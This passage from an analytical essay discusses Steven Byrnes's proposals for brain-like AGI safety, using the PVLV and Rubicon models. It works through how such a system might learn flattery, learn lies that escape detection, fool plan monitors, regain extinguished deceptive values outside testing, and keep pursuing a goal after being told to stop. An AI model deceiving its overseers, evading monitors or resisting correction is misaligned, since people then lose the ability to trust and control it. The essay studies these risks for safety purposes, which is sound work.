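He argues that a new system needs curiosity to explore enough to learn much, but that a system with only curiosity might study patterns in clouds forever and ignore people. He also argues that social drives aren't necessary for intelligence, since high-functioning sociopaths lack some of them and still understand the world.

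The strongest objection to this premise is that designers can choose only the drives they know how to write down. One of Byrnes's examples of a non-human drive is doing whatever a human supervisor wants, and he notes that nobody knows how to implement that drive.

The second premise is that the machine learns the value of cues and plans from its drives, and PVLV's model of the amygdala provides a detailed mechanism for this. The objection is that people value many things that nobody has rewarded them for. Byrnes imagines Bob, who takes pride in knowing about wine. Bob may have friends who admire wine experts, or he may love the taste and come to admire people who share his interest. Byrnes traces both routes back to innate rewards, including a reward for other people's approval, but PVLV has no social rewards and no way to learn from an imagined audience.

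The third premise is that a goal is itself a learned pattern, so the same drive can lead to different goals. Rubicon supports part of this. Its goal includes a plan and estimates of time and effort that depend on experience, so two thirsty animals can set off in different directions. But in the simulations, the orbitofrontal cortex represents outcomes that the programmers chose, such as water. The models therefore show that the same drive can lead to different plans. They don't show that an animal can acquire a new final aim, for which the evidence comes from people like Bob.

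Even Rubicon's limited flexibility is enough to let an AGI learn behavior its designers did not intend. Suppose they want it to be honest and helpful, so they reward it whenever a person looks pleased with its answer. If honest answers please people 70% of the time and flattering ones 95%, PVLV would learn values of 0.7 and 0.95, and the system would choose flattery. Byrnes expects this kind of error because how a speaker comes across predicts the listener's immediate reaction, so a system would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

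### Four places to intervene

Nobody has tested any of the following interventions in these models, and the simulations are small. The 2020 PVLV model learns about four rewards and four punishments, Herd and colleagues' network chooses among five plans, and Rubicon's simulated rodent walks down the arms of a maze. None includes a supervisor who might correct the system, or a reason for the system to deceive one. The comparison below assumes that a far larger machine would use the same mechanisms.

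| Where | What designers could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Choose what is rewarding | The machine gets the reward in a way they did not intend |
| Learned values | Monitor and retrain the predictions | Predictions fail in new situations, or old values return |
| Goal selection | Pick the goal, or veto bad ones | The goal the machine has learned differs from the one they meant |
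| Giving up | Make goals easier to abandon | The machine resists correction, or quits too easily |

### Choosing the drives

Byrnes argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that AI researchers have clarified the problem but not found a good solution, partly because they think too narrowly about what a reward function can be. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he distinguishes "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend on what a system does, from those that also depend on what it is thinking. He believes that behaviorist rewards, which include almost all those in the research literature, will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to misbehave.

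A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a lie gains the machine 1 and being caught costs it 10. If p is the chance of being caught, then

value of lying = 1 − 10p

At a 20% chance of being caught, lying is worth −1, so the machine tells the truth. If it finds a way to lie that people detect only 1% of the time, lying is worth 0.9. PVLV would learn the same thing, because an undetected lie brings no punishment and causes no dip in dopamine. The amygdala would learn to predict punishment from clumsy lies but not from skillful ones.

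People don't always behave like this, and Byrnes thinks this is because some human rewards respond to thoughts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) describes two of them. Sympathy reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy. Approval reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good about you, and he believes it grows into pride in being a certain kind of person. He would leave their opposites, the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer and the urge to provoke one, out of an AGI.

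Either drive could go badly wrong in a powerful machine. A machine with sympathy alone might keep everyone permanently drugged to maximize pleasure. One that wanted only admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that pride and respect for other people's preferences would hold back the pursuit of pleasure. He reasons that sympathy does nothing if it is extremely weak and overrides everything if it is extremely strong, so some strength in between should work.

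He admits that this argument isn't airtight and doesn't help to find the right strength. Competition between plans weakens the argument further. In the goal-selection network described earlier, a small difference in support grew until one plan dominated. A machine like that might go from ignoring sympathy to following it completely over a narrow range of settings, leaving little room for a useful balance.

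The machine would also have to sympathize with the right things. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and movement, but they still disagree about whether a fly deserves concern. An AGI might not care about people at all if its detectors were too narrow, and it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too broad. For this, Byrnes suggests using ordinary image and speech classifiers tuned to people. Connecting the reward to the machine's own concepts of human feelings, which programmers would have to find inside the network and label, is harder.

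Another worry is that people may behave well mainly because they might get caught. Byrnes concluded from examining his own honesty that pride matters more to him than fear of getting caught, because he dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. One person's introspection is weak evidence for how a machine would behave when nobody could catch it, and Byrnes says that such motives persist despite large differences in power only under certain conditions.

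He thinks pride of this kind is more likely to last if it grows out of something the machine already enjoys. He believes his own honesty began with an innate dislike of being confused. His preferred plan is therefore to build an AGI that enjoys working out what is true and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options instead of acting on its own. He expects this plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

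### Drives that can be satisfied

Another approach is to give the machine drives that it can satisfy with few resources. In the comments on Byrnes's July post, a reader cited a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to argue that a risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power.

Homeostatic drives, which measure how far the body is from a preferred level, already have this property. In the earlier example, an animal four units short of water has a drive of 4² = 16. A guaranteed three units would reduce the drive to 1, a reward of 15. A 50% chance of unlimited water is worth only 8, because the animal can't use more than four units. It should gamble only if the chance of success is above about 94%.

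Byrnes replied that a strong preference for guaranteed payment would also affect the advice the machine gave. If people pay for plans that sound good, a pleasing plan earns a guaranteed payment, while an honest plan may earn nothing because people reject it. The same preference that stops the machine from rebelling would therefore lead it to flatter people.

Homeostasis adds a second difficulty, because needs like thirst return. An animal that can plan years ahead therefore has a reason to control a well even if it needs little water today. A drive for something the machine needs only once would avoid this problem, but biological needs usually recur.

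### Monitoring and retraining learned values

Designers could add safety signals to Byrnes's scorecard. For example, they could train an extra predictor on labeled examples to estimate whether a plan would injure someone, and reject plans with a high score. In PVLV, injury would be one more outcome to predict, alongside water and shock. The main advantage is that people would know what the signal meant, even if they couldn't interpret the rest of the network.

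The danger is that a capable planner would search through many plans and find those the predictor misjudges. Byrnes gives the example of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. In 2022, researchers used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent was not good at Go and won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders.

If designers keep updating the predictor as the machine invents new technologies, they will eventually have to label situations where the labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop updating it, the machine's understanding of the world will change until the old predictions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds neither choice satisfactory but would mostly keep updating, since human values also keep changing with experience.

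The extinction experiments suggest a more specific risk. Suppose developers find that a system has learned to value misleading its testers, and they stop rewarding it for this until the behavior disappears. If the system learned as the 2020 PVLV model does, the extinction would apply only to the testing environment. The old value could then return in ordinary use, as an extinguished response does in renewal experiments when the animal leaves the setting where extinction took place.

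Repeating the correction in many contexts might help less than one would hope. The context inputs in the 2020 model don't overlap, so correction in twenty contexts would have no effect in the twenty-first. A network with overlapping representations of context should generalize better. Developers could test this in the existing model by making those inputs overlap and measuring how much of the extinguished response comes back in a new context.

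### Choosing a goal the machine already understands

Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2020 PVLV model and the first author of the decision-making simulation, has proposed a way to avoid the problem of writing human concepts into a reward function. The system would first learn about the world, and designers would then choose its goal from what it had learned. If it had a good concept of human welfare, they could make that concept its goal without defining welfare in code.

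In Rubicon, this would mean activating the chosen outcome in the orbitofrontal cortex and letting the rest of the network find a plan. Herd and colleagues built a network that did something similar on a small scale. It received its goal as an input and did much better than chance on new combinations of goal and situation. But its four goals were labels that the programmers had assigned, so nobody had to find a concept inside the network.

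Finding the right concept may be the hardest part. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists the problem of finding which parts of an unlabeled world model correspond to a human or to human values, if any do. He also doubts that designers could install a complicated idea expressed in ordinary language as a goal, though they might succeed with simple or concrete concepts, or with ones connected to people's feelings. A system that pursued something close to welfare, such as whatever people call welfare, might behave well for a long time before the difference showed.

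Designers could also check each goal when the AGI selects it. In Rubicon, the outcome, its value, the cost and the plan are all active just before the animal commits, so a monitor could examine them and block the gate. But if the frontal areas have separate gates, the monitor might never have access to the whole goal at once.

In Rubicon, active goals are short-term and larger aims stay in the background. A monitor that checks only the active goals might therefore approve a long series of harmless steps towards a harmful result. The monitor would also need access to the background aims.

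Strengthening NoGo to make the system more cautious in general blocks good plans along with bad ones, so it can't replace a monitor.

### Stopping a machine that has committed to a goal

Commitment could make a machine harder to correct. In the simple version of Rubicon's two value functions used earlier, an option is worth B − 1.5C during choice and B + F − C during pursuit, where B is the benefit, C the remaining cost and F a bonus for finishing. Suppose B is 10, C is 4 and F is 2, and the machine treats an instruction to stop as a loss of 6. The instruction would lower the option's value from 4 to −2 during choice, so the machine would drop it, but only from 8 to 2 during pursuit, so the machine would continue.

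| State | Value without the instruction | Value with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 10 − 6 = 4 | −2 |
| Pursuing | 10 + 2 − 4 = 8 | 2 |

The instruction would prevent the machine from starting the task but wouldn't stop it once it had started. Byrnes's theory has no separate pursuit state, so an instruction would have the same influence at any time. But a machine that understood its situation might still resist under either theory, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the machine off.

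The machine could also learn the wrong thing from being stopped. If the dopamine dip from giving up a goal followed a supervisor's visit, PVLV would learn to treat the supervisor as a cue for disappointment, and the machine might start to avoid supervisors. Designers could prevent this by blocking the dopamine signal whenever a person intervened, but then the machine also wouldn't learn that its goal had been a mistake, and might choose the same goal again.

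Lowering the threshold for giving up is the obvious remedy, but it would make the machine less persistent in general. It might abandon a hard but useful task at the first setback, or leave a dangerous one, such as repairing a gas pipe, half finished. It would also learn less from failing at tasks it had put little effort into. In the fishing game, the less persistent patients did no worse than the others, but abandoning a net put nobody at risk.

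A better design would separate correction from discouragement. A designer could add a signal that clears the whole goal on command, however much progress the machine had made, much as the arrival of juice clears the expectation of juice in the 2020 PVLV model.

The reward-bases model of Millidge and colleagues suggests a second kind of switch, which would set one drive to zero and immediately remove the value of every plan that served only that drive. Neither switch would be reliable if the machine could foresee its use and prevent it. Tests in Rubicon's arm maze could at least show whether the simulated rodent drops its goal cleanly when a switch is used halfway down an arm, and whether it later avoids that place.

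Byrnes ranks plans for a correctable assistant below his truth-seeking AGI. He expects an assistant motivated by people's immediate approval to flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval to brainwash them. He also argues that an assistant that helps people with whatever they are already doing wouldn't protect the world from someone else's dangerous system. This objection depends on his assumption that one group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two at most, and it is too late for a global ban. If development were slower, a machine that did modest tasks and reliably stopped on request would be much more valuable.

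### Will anyone build AGI this way?

Most AI developers are not trying to copy the brain. Large language models learn mainly by predicting human text, and they already follow instructions and accept correction much of the time. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer says he sought out Byrnes after finding that the coding assistant Claude Code had become very capable while remaining friendly and easy to correct. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a qualitatively different system. He thinks language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation, so their good behavior gives little reassurance about machines that learn their goals from reward. If language models reach AGI first, an AGI's goals will depend much less on innate drives than he expects.

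Another group of critics accepts that AGI may have strange motives but doubts that it needs human-like drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behavior in the situations where it could go rogue. This would be easier to achieve than reproducing human sympathy. But a machine with long-term aims might still find a harmful way to pursue them that its other principles happen to permit, a problem that Byrnes also worries about.

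Some supporters of brain-inspired AI hope that it will be safer because it is more like us. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the Astera Institute, says he expects biological principles to lead to systems that are more naturally aligned with how people think. Byrnes's division of the brain gives a reason for doubt, because engineers could copy the cortex and striatum but attach a reward function unlike anything in a human brain. He expects this to happen unless someone prevents it. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, calls his division a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature.

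Astera has made the best-funded attempt to build AGI from neuroscience described here. Its Obelisk team worked on how an agent adapts to a changing world, how it connects rare rewards with the actions that led to them, and how planning arises. According to Astera's *AGI Program*, the team tested its ideas on reinforcement learning tasks where people did much better than the best AI. PVLV and Rubicon address the same problems, but Astera's description of Obelisk doesn't mention them or O'Reilly. A later version, Astera's *Neuro-AI*, has much the same text without the name Obelisk.

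In February 2026, McCaleb announced that Dileep George, previously at Google DeepMind, would lead Astera's AGI research, with more than $1 billion in support over the next decade. George earlier helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns, and his team plans to build models of the world that support long-range planning. The announcement doesn't mention PVLV or Rubicon either, and Astera was still hiring at the time, so there is no public sign that any laboratory has built or is building an AGI on these models.

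Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, writes that his colleagues who are trying to build brain-like AGI do not all share his view of the risk of human extinction. He also thinks that new AGI projects founded to be safer than the others, including Astera, have made the situation worse. Astera promised to consider the safety implications before releasing Obelisk's code or results, and McCaleb says the new effort will follow the institute's commitment to open science. The two policies could conflict because, in Byrnes's worst case, other groups could copy the first working brain-like AGI within months.
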